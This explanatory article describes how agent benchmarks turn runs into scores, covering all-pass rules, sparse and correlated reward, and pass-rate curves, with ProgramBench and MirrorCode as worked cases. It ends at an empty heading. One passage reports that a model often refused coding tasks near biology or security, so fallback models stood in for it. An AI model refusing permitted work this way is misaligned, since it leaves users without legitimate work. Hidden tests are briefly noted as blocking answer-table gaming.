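# Sparse and correlated reward in agent benchmarks, and how scoring conceals partial progress

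## How an agent's run becomes a score

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. It reads files, runs commands or clicks through web pages until it declares the task finished or reaches a limit. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a method for scoring the results. People use it to compare systems with each other and from year to year. Most readers see only a percentage on a leaderboard, and the steps that turn the agent's work into that percentage lose information. The loss is worst when a task earns its point only if every test passes, because very different systems can then all score close to zero.

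### From task to leaderboard

A *task* is one job with fixed starting material and fixed conditions for success. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 60 software engineering tasks. Each task pairs a copy of a code repository with a request of the kind senior engineers receive, such as "Migrate these API tokens to secure hashes".

The model works inside a *scaffold* (many papers say "harness"), the software that gives it tools, prompts, memory and limits. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. The scaffold can greatly affect the score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, gave the same 45 bug-fixing tasks to several models in four scaffolds, with four attempts at each task. The model MiniMax M3 solved 30.6% on average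 in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 62.8% in the open-source OpenCode. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview did better than MiniMax M3 in Codex CLI, with 36.1%, but worse in OpenCode, with 32.2%. A leaderboard row that names only a model therefore omits much of what produced the score. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, also include the model's reasoning-effort setting, and treat the model, scaffold and setting as one system.

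A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task. In sudo L7, each of 19 models makes three runs per task. Each run lasts at most five hours, and the agent has no web search and nobody to answer its questions. The run leaves a final state made up of changed files, new records and perhaps a closing message. An agent's account of its work can differ from that state. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent says at the end that it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

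A *check* is one automatic or judged test of a run's result, which the run either passes or fails. Heiner and colleagues use 1,287 checks for their 60 tasks, with a median of 22 per task. A grading model reads the record of the run, executes the code and returns a verdict on every check. A verdict of "partial" counts as a failure. A run's *pass rate* is the share of its task's checks that it passes.

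A rule then combines each run's verdicts into a success or a failure. In sudo L7, 374 of the checks are decisive, about six per task, and a run succeeds if it passes every decisive check of its task, regardless of the others. The benchmark averages the results over the three runs at each task, then over the 60 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the board in November 2026 with 52.2%, or 94 successful runs out of 180. Scoring reduced 3,861 verdicts on the model's work to 180 successes or failures, and those to one number. The leaderboard lists that number as "Score", and Heiner and colleagues also call it a "pass rate". It is a share of runs, whereas the pass rate defined above is a share of checks. Papers use the term both ways, and the two quantities can differ widely.

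### Exact match, strict compatibility and the all-pass rule

Under *exact match* scoring, a run passes only if its output is identical to the reference output, which the benchmark's designers consider correct. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of how well agents estimate and control their running time, reports that AssistantBench scores answers this way, although AssistantBench's designers also publish a more lenient accuracy measure.

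Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) list several looser checks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, including searching for the right answer inside a longer reply, running program tests, comparing the state the agent leaves behind with the expected one, and asking a language model to judge. They warn that whole-string comparisons must allow for other wordings of the same answer. But where the task prescribes a format, they count a departure from it as a true failure, which seems right. The hard cases are those where nobody told the agent how precise to be. For example, Anthropic reports a grader that penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

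*Strict compatibility* requires a result to behave exactly as an existing program or interface does, quirks included. If an old tool lists "file10" before "file2", a replacement that puts them in numerical order fails, even though its users may well like the change. Because strict compatibility covers a whole product rather than one output, designers usually need many exact-match checks to test for it. In *ProgramBench* (2026), for example, agents rebuild programs, and the tests compare the results with the original programs' observable behaviour.

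The *all-pass rule* gives a run 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. Write 1 for a passed check and 0 for a failed one, and call the results of a task's *n* checks *c*₁ to *c*ₙ. Then:

- all-pass score = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ
- pass rate = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) / *n*

A single zero makes the whole product zero but lowers the pass rate by only 1/*n*. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the product rule to 2,294 problems from open-source Python projects. The system writes a patch, which counts as a solution if it applies successfully and passes all the tests for that problem. Each problem has about 121 tests on average. Roughly nine of them failed before the human developers' repair and passed after it. The others mostly check that what already worked still works.

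Such rules appeal to benchmark designers for several reasons. Jimenez and colleagues wanted problems that were hard for models but easy to verify, and a machine can run unit tests without anyone reading the patch. Anthropic's guide lists speed, low cost, objectivity and reproducibility among the strengths of code-based checks, whereas human graders are slow and expensive. The all-pass rule also saves designers from having to decide how much each test is worth. It suits some kinds of work, such as software patches, because a patch that fixes one fault but breaks the login page is not ready to ship. Heiner and colleagues say they made their rule strict on purpose, because one overstated claim in a colleague's report makes a reviewer doubt the rest.

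Researchers disagreed early on about whether strict accuracy was enough. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) reported both strict accuracy and the share of tests passed for a set of programming problems, because strict accuracy alone might obscure real improvements in the models of the time. They thought later work might need only strict accuracy, once models were capable enough. Two months later, OpenAI's researchers dropped the share of tests passed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They thought it had served only to reduce the variance of the measurements while strict accuracy was so low.

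A stable test's verdict is hard to dispute because anyone who reruns the test gets the same result, but the test itself can be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company gave up on a vetted version of SWE-bench because of growing contamination, meaning that models had seen the material in training. It recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. By July, an audit in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* had found that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken. Judged checks are even easier to dispute. When two software engineers marked the same work for the sudo L7 study, they agreed on 85% of 293 verdicts.

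### Sparse and correlated reward

*Sparse reward* is reward that is zero for nearly all runs, so it seldom distinguishes one run from another. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards for its attempts and can learn little when almost all the rewards are zero. Benchmarks have a similar problem even when nobody trains on them. Chi and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no result hides the difference between failing narrowly and failing completely.

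The APPS results of Hendrycks and colleagues are a clean case. On the hardest problems, taken from programming competitions, all four models had a strict accuracy of 0.00%. Yet GPT-Neo passed 6.54% of the test cases on those problems and GPT-3 passed 0.21%, a thirtyfold difference that the strict column cannot register. (GPT-Neo had trained on the APPS problems and GPT-3 had not, so the comparison says little about which was the better model in general.)

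How sparse the reward is depends on the agents being tested as much as on the scoring rule. In 2023 the best model on SWE-bench solved 1.96% of the problems. Later models solved more than 80% of the vetted version, where a solution still has to pass all the tests. On long tasks, reward becomes sparse again. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) has 108 computer-use tasks with an average of 27 checkpoints each, which are intermediate or component results that earn partial credit. In the published results, the best agent met every checkpoint on 20.6% of the tasks, but scored 54.8% with partial credit. Much of its progress was therefore in runs that an all-pass rule scores as zero, the same as if the agent had done nothing.

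*Correlated reward* is reward from checks or tasks that pass and fail together because they depend on the same behaviour. It can arise within one task or across many, with different consequences.

Within a task, one fault can fail many checks. In *SaaSBench* (2026), where agents build business software, an agent that never starts the application gets zero on every check that needs it running. *SaaSBench* describes this as fair and preferable to silently dropping those checks. That position is defensible, since software that does not start is useless, but it means the number of zeros does not show how many faults there were.

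Results can also be correlated across tasks that share a code base, a tool or a test machine. All 2,294 SWE-bench problems come from 12 repositories, so a scaffold that cannot handle one project's test set-up may fail every problem from that project. Anthropic gives the example of a machine with too little memory, which can cause many separate runs to fail for a reason unrelated to the agent's ability. Because of such correlation, 2,294 problems from 12 projects provide less evidence about a system than 2,294 unrelated problems would. A benchmark can have correlation within tasks or across tasks without having both. For instance, the ten checks of each task might test unrelated things, while every task begins with the same login page.

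### One task, ten checks, four runs

To compare the two scores in a hypothetical task, an agent must write a program that turns a folder of invoices into a monthly summary. Six of the task's ten checks depend on parsing dates, including those for the monthly totals, the sort order and the list of overdue bills. The agent makes four runs.

| Run | What went wrong | Checks passed | All-pass score | Pass rate |
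|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The program does not start | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| B | The program swaps day and month | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | One column heading lacks its currency sign | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| D | Nothing | 10 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Mean | | | 0.25 | 0.575 |

The 0.25 correctly measures how often the agent delivers a finished program, but it doesn't show how far the other three runs got. If A, B and C had all left an empty folder, the score would still be 0.25.

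The mean pass rate of 0.575 does separate those runs, but it doesn't show whether any run completed the task. Four runs that passed 4, 6, 6 and 7 checks would have the same mean, even though none of the four programs would meet the specification. Designers can avoid choosing between the two scores by computing both from the same checks. *ClawForge* (2026) does this for 362 command-line tasks and uses the partial score to distinguish runs that nearly succeeded from runs that failed early.

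The pass rate makes run B look much worse than run C, at 0.4 against 0.9, although they got the same number of behaviours right. The task tests five behaviours, dates and four others, and each run got four right. B failed all six date checks because of one fault, and putting the day and month in the right order, perhaps by changing a single line, would make all six pass. B's pass rate also depends on how many date checks the designer happened to write. With two instead of six, the same program would have passed four checks out of six, for a pass rate of 0.67. The all-pass rule avoids this problem because duplicate checks do not change B's result.

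Run A is harder to judge. It too may have only one fault, such as a missing file, but nobody can tell whether the program would pass ten checks or none until someone fixes that fault.

### Questions to ask about a score

A reader who has only the 0.25, or only the 0.575, cannot tell which of these situations lies behind it. The questions that would settle the matter build on one another, and the later ones are as much for the people who design the scoring:

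1. On which behaviour do most of the points depend, and how often do agents achieve it?
2. What score does the all-pass rule give to a system that passes most of its checks?
3. Can an agent earn the missing points at all, or do broken tasks withhold them?
4. Would a different scoring rule put the systems in a different order?
5. Is the gap between two systems larger than chance would produce, given that tasks share causes of failure?
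6. Into which parts can a designer divide a task, so that each part deserves credit of its own?
7. How should those parts combine into one score, and which failures should still bring it to zero?
8. Which number belongs at the top of the leaderboard, and what should its publisher print beside it?

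## Finding where the points lie: rebuilding programs with exactly matching output

To find out which behaviour most of a benchmark's points depend on, a reader has to know how far the failed runs got and which checks they failed. ProgramBench and MirrorCode, two benchmarks from 2026, are useful examples because they set almost the same task under the same all-pass rule but have produced very different scores. In both, the agent must rebuild a command-line program. It may run the original as often as it likes and read the documentation, but it cannot read the code. Claude Opus 4.7 completed none of the tasks in ProgramBench but had a solve rate of 56% in MirrorCode.

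### How ProgramBench got its tests

The 200 tasks in *ProgramBench* come from open-source projects. The median project has 8,635 lines of code and the largest has 2.7 million. The projects range from fairly simple tools, such as fzf, which filters lists as the user types, to programs as large as FFmpeg, which processes video, or the PHP interpreter. The agent submits source code and a script that builds it. It can choose any programming language and any structure, because the tests compare only the program's behavior with the original's.

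A separate AI agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the tests. Unlike the agents under evaluation, it could read the original source code. For each project, it ran the original program on many inputs and wrote tests based on what it observed, such as checks that the output contains a certain phrase or that a certain file appears. It tracked which lines of the source code its tests exercised and wrote more tests to reach the rest. An automatic filter then flagged weak tests, such as those that check only the exit code, and the agent revised them. The designers discarded every test that the original program did not pass reliably or that a dummy program could pass. That left 248,853 tests, with between 224 and 14,645 per task and a median of 770.

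How the tests were generated affects where the points are. A mature program usually contains a lot of code for rare options and malformed input, so tests written to reach as many lines as possible cover that code as well as the commands people use every day. In a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests exercised 79.7% of the source lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. This broad coverage makes a pass rate hard to interpret, because a copy that passes 90% of the tests might do everything an ordinary user wants or might get an everyday command wrong. *ProgramBench* warns that the share of tests passed does not reliably track the share of the program that works.

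Duplicate tests can distort the pass rate further, as the six date checks did in the invoice example. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a separate set of 50 tasks with the same design, adds controls against duplicate tests. The number of tests per task also varies widely in ProgramBench. The task with the most tests has about 6% of the total, so pooling every test into one percentage would give that program as much weight as 19 programs with the median number of tests. ProgramBench avoids this by scoring each task separately.

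A run *resolves* a task if its program passes every test and the run does not count as cheating. A task is *almost resolved* if the program passes at least 95% of the tests, so a program can fail 38 of 770 tests, or 732 of 14,645, and still qualify.

### Nine zeros and the runs behind them

In the May 2026 results, nine models each attempted every task once, with at most 1,000 steps and six hours per attempt. No model resolved any task. By the looser measure, Claude Opus 4.7 almost resolved 3.0% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 1.6%. The other six, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4, scored 0.0%.

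A cumulative curve of pass rates recovers much of what those figures leave out. To draw one, choose a threshold *x* between 0 and 1 and find the share of runs whose pass rate is at least *x*. For *N* runs:

*S*(*x*) = (number of runs with a pass rate of at least *x*) / *N*

Then plot *S*(*x*) for every threshold. The curve starts at 1, because every run has a pass rate of at least zero, and it can only stay level or fall as the threshold rises. Its height at *x* = 1 is the all-pass score, and its height at *x* = 0.95 is the share of tasks almost resolved. (A cumulative curve can also show the share of runs below each threshold, so it is worth checking the axis.)

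The area under the curve equals the mean pass rate. Of the four invoice runs, with pass rates of 0, 0.4, 0.9 and 1, three quarters reach any threshold up to 0.4, half reach any threshold between 0.4 and 0.9, and a quarter reach anything higher. The area is therefore 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.575, the same as the mean calculated earlier. The all-pass score is the height of the curve at its right-hand end, while the mean pass rate reduces the whole curve to one number. Neither score shows whether the failed runs cluster close to a full pass or far below it.

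*ProgramBench* plots a curve for each model. Its published figures are also enough to work out three points for all nine models together:

| Pass rate of at least | Runs, out of 1,800 | Share of runs | Models with at least one such run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 95% | about 14 | 0.8% | 3 |
| 75% | 207 | 11.5% | 9 |

At a threshold of 75%, every model in the table scores above zero, but almost nine runs in ten still fell below that threshold. Lowering the bar from 100% to 95% would have raised the best model's score only from 0% to 3%. Most of the missing points therefore depended on large amounts of behaviour that the agents had not reproduced, not on one pedantic test in each of hundreds of nearly finished programs.

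The 207 better runs came from 88 of the tasks. No model reached 75% on the other 112, so scores on those tasks did not separate the nine models at that threshold or above. The models also tended to struggle with the same programs, and all did better on simpler utilities such as fzf than on FFmpeg or the PHP interpreter. A benchmark of 200 tasks can therefore have far fewer that are useful for comparing models, and which ones are useful depends on the threshold and the models tested.

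Agents chose to submit their work in 98.1% of the runs and ran out of time in the rest, so lack of time does not explain the shortfall. GPT 5.4 typically stopped after 17 commands, having written 96% of its final code in a single edit, and on average it made only 1.2 changes to existing files per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically issued 868 commands and returned to its files much more often. The agents never saw the tests, so they had to decide which behaviours to look for and when the copy was good enough. Some of the points on ProgramBench probably depend as much on persistence as on the ability to write the code.

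### Later ProgramBench scores

On 11 May 2026, the official *ProgramBench* leaderboard showed that GPT 5.5, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, had resolved one task (0.5%) and almost resolved 27 (13.5%). Lieret (2026) noted in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that the model had solved the task at two reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python. GPT 5.5 resolved only one more task than Claude Opus 4.7 had in the original results, but it almost resolved 21 more. Most of this improvement does not appear in the leaderboard's main column, which counts only resolved tasks.

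By September, complete solutions were less rare. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists a score of 7.00% ± 1.81 for Claude Fable 5.1 on what appears to be ProgramBench (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). The margin is consistent with 14 resolved tasks out of 200. The model ranked third of 66.

It is less clear which model earned that 7%. Claude Fable 5.1 often refused requests that came close to biology or computer security, so Vals AI set up two other Claude models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, to take over when it did. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about the earlier Claude Fable 5, reports that a fallback model stepped in on 100% of ProgramBench. If the same happened with Fable 5.1, the score reflects the fallback models more than Fable 5.1 itself.

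### MirrorCode and its near-passes

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, developed MirrorCode with METR, which measures what AI agents can do. Its 25 target programs include Unix utilities, compression tools, interpreters and cryptography software. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, some from the original project, some from real-world data and some written with help from language models.

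MirrorCode compares output more strictly than ProgramBench, where a test may look for a single phrase. In MirrorCode, the new program must produce exactly the same text as the original on both stdout, which carries ordinary results, and stderr, which carries error messages. One wrong word in an error message therefore fails a test, just as a wrong calculation does. The agent solves the task only if its program passes every test.

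On the other hand, MirrorCode's agents get far more help. They can run their program against about two thirds of the tests as often as they like without ending the run. The remaining tests, 34% on average, stay hidden until scoring. Without hidden tests, an agent could pass by storing a table of the right answers. For most programs in the MirrorCode paper, an attempt could also use up to a billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), with no time limit. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, one run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7's runs on ProgramBench cost $3.81 on average.

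Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives Opus 4.7 the highest solve rate in the paper, 56%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. According to the same article, failed attempts typically pass 90% or more of the tests. These are *near-passes*, runs that pass most of their checks but fail under the all-pass rule. On ProgramBench, by contrast, most runs passed less than 75% of the tests.

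Clark (2026), quoting further results from the paper in the newsletter *Import AI 466*, reports that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run. Another four had a run that passed more than 99% of the tests, and the remaining four had no run above 99%. Lowering the threshold by one percentage point would therefore raise the number of programs with a successful run from 17 to 21. These counts use the best run on each program from any model, so the share of programs with a perfect run (68%) can exceed the best model's average solve rate (56%). The agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also had particular trouble with a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

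The clearest near-pass is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. They failed one edge case in a rarely used command for changing date annotations, so their pass rate was 0.9995 and their all-pass score was 0.

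Epoch AI presents gotree as an example of a long task that AI can already solve, but explains in a footnote that none of the copies strictly solved it. Both statements are fair. A score of 2,000 out of 2,001 is enough to show that AI can write a program of that size, but someone whose scripts use the date command still cannot replace the old program with the new one.

The visible tests seem a likelier reason than program size for Claude Opus 4.7 coming so much closer to finishing in MirrorCode than in ProgramBench. Program size cannot be the whole reason, since gotree has more code than the median project in ProgramBench. An agent can learn from a failed test that a behaviour is missing, then rerun the test to confirm the repair. In ProgramBench, an agent has to think of the right command before it can notice the gap. MirrorCode's larger budgets also let agents use the test feedback for longer.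 But the two benchmarks differ in their programs, tests, scaffolds and limits, so the contribution of each difference cannot be determined from the published scores. Researchers could measure the effect of visible tests by giving ProgramBench's agents two thirds of the tests and seeing how far the curve moves.

Memorisation may also account for some of the points. The target programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised programs and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did. It concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but cannot rule out that it helped.

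### Two configurations of one benchmark

MirrorCode's public leaderboard uses a different selection of tasks and different limits from the paper, and Epoch AI warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

| | Paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | 15, all medium or large |
| Languages the agent must write in | Six for small and medium programs | Two per program, usually Go and Ada |
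| Token budget per attempt | 1 billion, except on large programs | 10 billion |
| Time limit | None | 7 days |

The choice of programs could matter more than anything else in the table. The Decoder reports that all the models reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, while none solved any of the large ones. Ten of the 25 programs are small. If every program counts equally, a model that always solved only those ten would score 40% in the paper's configuration and 0% on the leaderboard. A reader commenting under *The Epoch Brief* similarly complains that the simplest tasks contribute most of the 56%. The complaint looks justified, at least as a warning against reading 56% as the chance of success on a typical large program.

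The limits can change scores in either direction. The leaderboard allows ten times as many tokens for a medium program, but the 19-day run would have exceeded the seven-day limit. A model's score can therefore drop from one configuration to the other even if the model hasn't become worse at anything.

### From near-passes to the checks that block them

The same analysis works for any benchmark that releases the pass rate of each run. An analyst can plot the cumulative curve for each system and read its height at 100%, at one or two thresholds just below, such as 99% and 95%, and at one much lower, such as 75% or 50%. If the curve drops steeply near 100%, many runs came close, and a few failed checks may account for most of the lost points. If it is already near zero at 75%, the agents are missing much more than a few details. Separate curves for small and large tasks are useful because a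 single average can combine easy tasks that every system completes with hard ones that none does.

A curve shows how many runs came close to passing, but a reader needs the result of every check to learn what stopped them. With those results, the reader can list the checks that each near-pass at one task failed, and group the checks that fail for the same reason. The reader can then count, for each reason, the runs that would pass if only that fault were fixed.

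Suppose ten runs attempt a task with 400 checks. None passes them all, but six pass at least 95%. Three of those six fail only one check, on date formats. The fourth fails the date check and seven checks on the wording of error messages. The fifth fails only the seven wording checks. The sixth fails the date check and twelve checks on how the program lines up accented text.

| Cause | Near-passes affected | Failed verdicts | Runs that would pass after this repair alone |
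|---|---|---|---|
| Date format | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Wording of error messages | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| Alignment of accented text | 1 | 12 | 0 |

The all-pass score depends mostly on the date format, although the error messages account for the most failed verdicts, 14 of 31. Repairing the date format alone would raise the score from 0 to 0.3, while repairing the error messages alone would raise it only to 0.1. Repairing both would raise it to 0.5, more than the sum of the separate gains, because the fourth run scores nothing until both are repaired.

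In real results, each near-pass may fail a different check, in which case the agents' problem is more likely to be general unreliability over a long job than any single behaviour. With gotree, however, the best copies all failed on the same edge case, so they missed a full score because of one behaviour of one command. A reader can then ask how much that behaviour matters and whether an agent had a fair chance to discover it. Critics of ProgramBench's hidden tests dispute that agents get a fair chance.

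Separating visible test failures from hidden ones in MirrorCode is also useful because they call for different remedies. An agent that fails a visible test could have known about the fault, so it either could not fix it or stopped too early. If an agent fails only hidden tests, its program may work on the examples but miss a more general rule.

Few leaderboards publish enough data for all of these analyses. Stanford's AIMS lab keeps a *ProgramBench* database with fractional scores for each model and task, which is enough to plot a cumulative curve. Identifying the blocking checks requires saving the finished programs and recording each test's result separately. Outside researchers can do this with new runs, because ProgramBench's code, MirrorCode's scaffold and 22 of MirrorCode's 25 programs are public.

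## Calculating what an all-pass rule does to a score

An all-pass rule can turn a very high pass rate on individual checks into a score close to zero. How far the score falls depends on how often each check passes, how many checks there are and whether they tend to fail together. A reader can calculate the effect with a few simplifying assumptions.

### When checks fail independently

Suppose each check passes with probability *p*, and the result of one check has no bearing on the others. The chance of passing the first two is *p* × *p*, the chance of passing the first three is *p* × *p* × *p*, and so on. For *n* checks:

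all-pass score = *p*ⁿ

Each check the designer adds lowers the all-pass score but leaves the mean pass rate over many runs at *p*.

The median ProgramBench task has 770 tests. With *p* = 0.99, the all-pass score is 0.99⁷⁷⁰, or about 0.0004, so an agent would need about 2,300 attempts to complete the task once. With *p* = 0.999, the score is about 0.46, roughly a thousand times as high, even though both agents pass at least 99% of the tests.

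The weaker agent fails 7.7 tests per run on average, and the better one fails 0.77. When *p* is close to 1, the all-pass score is roughly *e* to the power of minus the average number of failures, so it stays tiny until that average falls to one or two.

The same formula applies when an agent must get every step in a chain right. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges it to show that an agent with accuracy *p* per step can complete a chain of up to ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps with probability *s*. An agent therefore has an even chance of completing about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and about 693 at 99.9%.

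Their experiments also show where the formula fails. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half its attempts were still error-free by turn 15. Its accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation, and models made more mistakes when more of the earlier totals were wrong. One early mistake can therefore cause others, which violates the formula's assumption that turns are independent. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

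### When checks fail in groups

A program with 770 tests rarely has 770 unrelated behaviours. Suppose the tests cover 40 features, with 19 or 20 tests for each, and the tests for a feature either all pass or all fail. If each feature works with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the all-pass score is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45. If all 770 tests were independent, each with the same 0.98 pass rate, the score would be about 2 in 10 million.

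The average run fails 15.4 tests in both cases. Independent failures are spread across practically every run, whereas grouped failures occur 19 or 20 at a time and leave almost half the runs with none. Correlation raises the all-pass score because it concentrates the same number of failures in fewer runs.

Repeated attempts at a task follow the same arithmetic. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, imagine an agent that succeeds on 20% of its attempts at three quarters of the tasks and 80% at the rest, for an average of 35%. If every task had a 35% success rate, three attempts at a task would all succeed 4% of the time. With the mixture, all three succeed 13% of the time, almost entirely because of the easier tasks. Real agents' results cluster in this way too. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding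 by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were either all successes or all failures. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent.

When checks are correlated, each one provides less information. In the 40-feature program, one test per feature would determine the results of the other 730. Checks by human or AI judges can overlap as well. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), five criteria for marking reports measured perhaps two or three underlying qualities. Even the least related pair, factual accuracy and usable presentation, had a correlation of 0.45.

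In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) calculates how correlation between tests affects an all-pass rule's ability to separate good models from flawed ones. In his hypothetical case, a good model passes each of 20 tests with probability 0.95, and a flawed one passes each with probability 0.3. If the tests are independent, the good model passes all 20 with probability 0.358, and the flawed one with probability of about one in 30 billion. Pollanen then adds a hidden factor that affects every test, with a correlation of 0.3 between the scores behind the pass-or-fail results. The good model's chance rises to 0.555, and the flawed model's rises to about one in 1,100. Correlation therefore lets more good models pass every test, but it also makes a full pass much weaker evidence that a model is good.

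### Between independence and whole groups

Most real checks are somewhere between these extremes. A common way to model them is to let *p* vary from run to run, so that all the checks in a good run have a high chance of passing and all those in a bad run a lower one. If *p* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters *a* and *b*, the number of passed checks follows a *beta-binomial* distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use the same construction for groups of related questions. The mean pass rate is *a* / (*a* + *b*), the correlation between any two checks is 1 / (*a* + *b* + 1), and

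all-pass score = *a*/(*a*+*b*) × (*a*+1)/(*a*+*b*+1) × … × (*a*+*n*−1)/(*a*+*b*+*n*−1)

Each factor is the chance of passing the next check after passing all the earlier ones. For a mean pass rate of 0.98 and a correlation of 0.1, *a* is 8.82 and *b* is 0.18. The first check passes with probability 0.98. After ten passes the next one passes with probability 0.991, and after a hundred with probability 0.998, because a long streak suggests a good run. Over 770 checks the product is about 0.44. Late checks are uninformative because, after a hundred passes, the next result is nearly certain.

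But correlation alone does not determine the score. In the 40-feature program, the average correlation between two tests is only about 0.024, because most pairs belong to different features. A beta-binomial model with the same correlation and mean pass rate gives an all-pass score of 0.085, not 0.45. Grouping the checks by cause, as in the earlier analysis of near-passes, is better than relying on one correlation figure. The beta-binomial model suits faults that affect a whole run, such as general carelessness, while the feature model suits separate bugs.

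### Where the points lie

The feature model makes it possible to calculate how much each improvement raises the score. The table again assumes 40 independent features per task, and gives results for a benchmark of 200 such tasks.

| Pass rate | Average number of broken features | All-pass score | Expected tasks solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| 0.85 | 6 | 0.0015 | 0.3 |
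| 0.90 | 4 | 0.015 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.13 | 26 |
| 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 89 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 134 |

An agent that raises its feature pass rate from 80% to 90% halves its number of broken features but gains only three tasks. Going from 98% to 99% also halves that number, but gains 45 tasks. An agent needs a pass rate of 98.3% to earn half the available points.

A developer whose models improve steadily would therefore see scores stagnate for years and then jump. The finite number of tasks makes the early scores look even flatter, because an agent with a pass rate of 0.85 has about a 74% chance of solving none of the 200 tasks.

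Where the jump occurs depends on the number of features per task, which nobody has measured for most benchmarks. With 10 features per task, a per-feature pass rate of 0.90 would give a score of 0.35. Real tasks also vary in size and difficulty, so agents start completing the small ones at lower pass rates, and the overall score rises more gradually than the table suggests.

### One cause that fails every check

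Some faults affect more than one feature. If a ProgramBench agent's build script fails, all 770 tests fail with it. Leaving no output can have the same effect, as can a wrong output format on a benchmark that uses exact match. In *AgentTime*, 56 of 1,991 runs scored zero because they left nothing to grade. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models, most of them small or older, and found that 21% of runs included a reply that the scaffold could not read as a valid action.

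To include such a cause in the calculation, let *g* be the probability that a run avoids it, and let *q* be the probability that each of *m* features works when it does:

- all-pass score = *g* × *q*ᵐ
- mean pass rate = *g* × *q*

Suppose 70% of an agent's programs build, and each of the 40 features in those programs works with probability 0.99. The all-pass score is 0.47 and the mean pass rate is 0.69. Putting 0.69 into the power formula as the chance that each feature works would give an all-pass score of less than one in a million. The build failures show up in the cumulative curve of pass rates, which drops from 1 to 0.7 immediately above zero and then stays nearly level until close to 100%. Fixing the builds alone would raise the all-pass score to 0.67.

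Timeouts can produce the same kind of gain. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes a model whose score on a set of SWE-bench Verified problems rose from 0.19 to 0.33 after further training, with unfinished runs counted as zero. Among finished runs, the mean score fell from 0.652 to 0.541. Those figures imply that the share of finished runs roughly doubled, from 29% to 61%. The model had learned to complete attempts on harder problems that it used to abandon, and these lowered the average. The gain is real, since an agent that runs out of time is no use, but readers can't tell from the headline score that it came from finishing more runs.

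### One skill that every task needs

If every task in a benchmark requires the same skill, an agent without that skill scores zero on the whole benchmark, just as a failed build gives a single task a score of zero. Suppose all 200 tasks require the agent to operate a program that redraws its screen after each keystroke. An agent that can't do this scores zero, even if it could handle 99% of the other features. The next version learns the skill and scores 67%. A reader might mistake the 67-point gain for a broad improvement across 200 different problems, when the model has changed abruptly in one respect.

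Correlation across tasks works differently from correlation within a task. It leaves the average score where it was and changes how the results are distributed. If each task independently has a 10% chance of success, most agents will solve about 20 of the 200. If success depends entirely on one skill that a tenth of agents have, nine agents in ten solve nothing and the tenth solves everything. The average is 10% either way. (It also makes the usual error bars too narrow.)

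Pass rates may not help to diagnose a missing skill. If the agent needs the skill at the start, for example to get past a login page, every later check fails too, and the pass rate is as uninformative as the all-pass score. An analyst then has to read the run records, or complete the missing step for the agent and see how far it gets.

### The 2023 dispute over sudden gains

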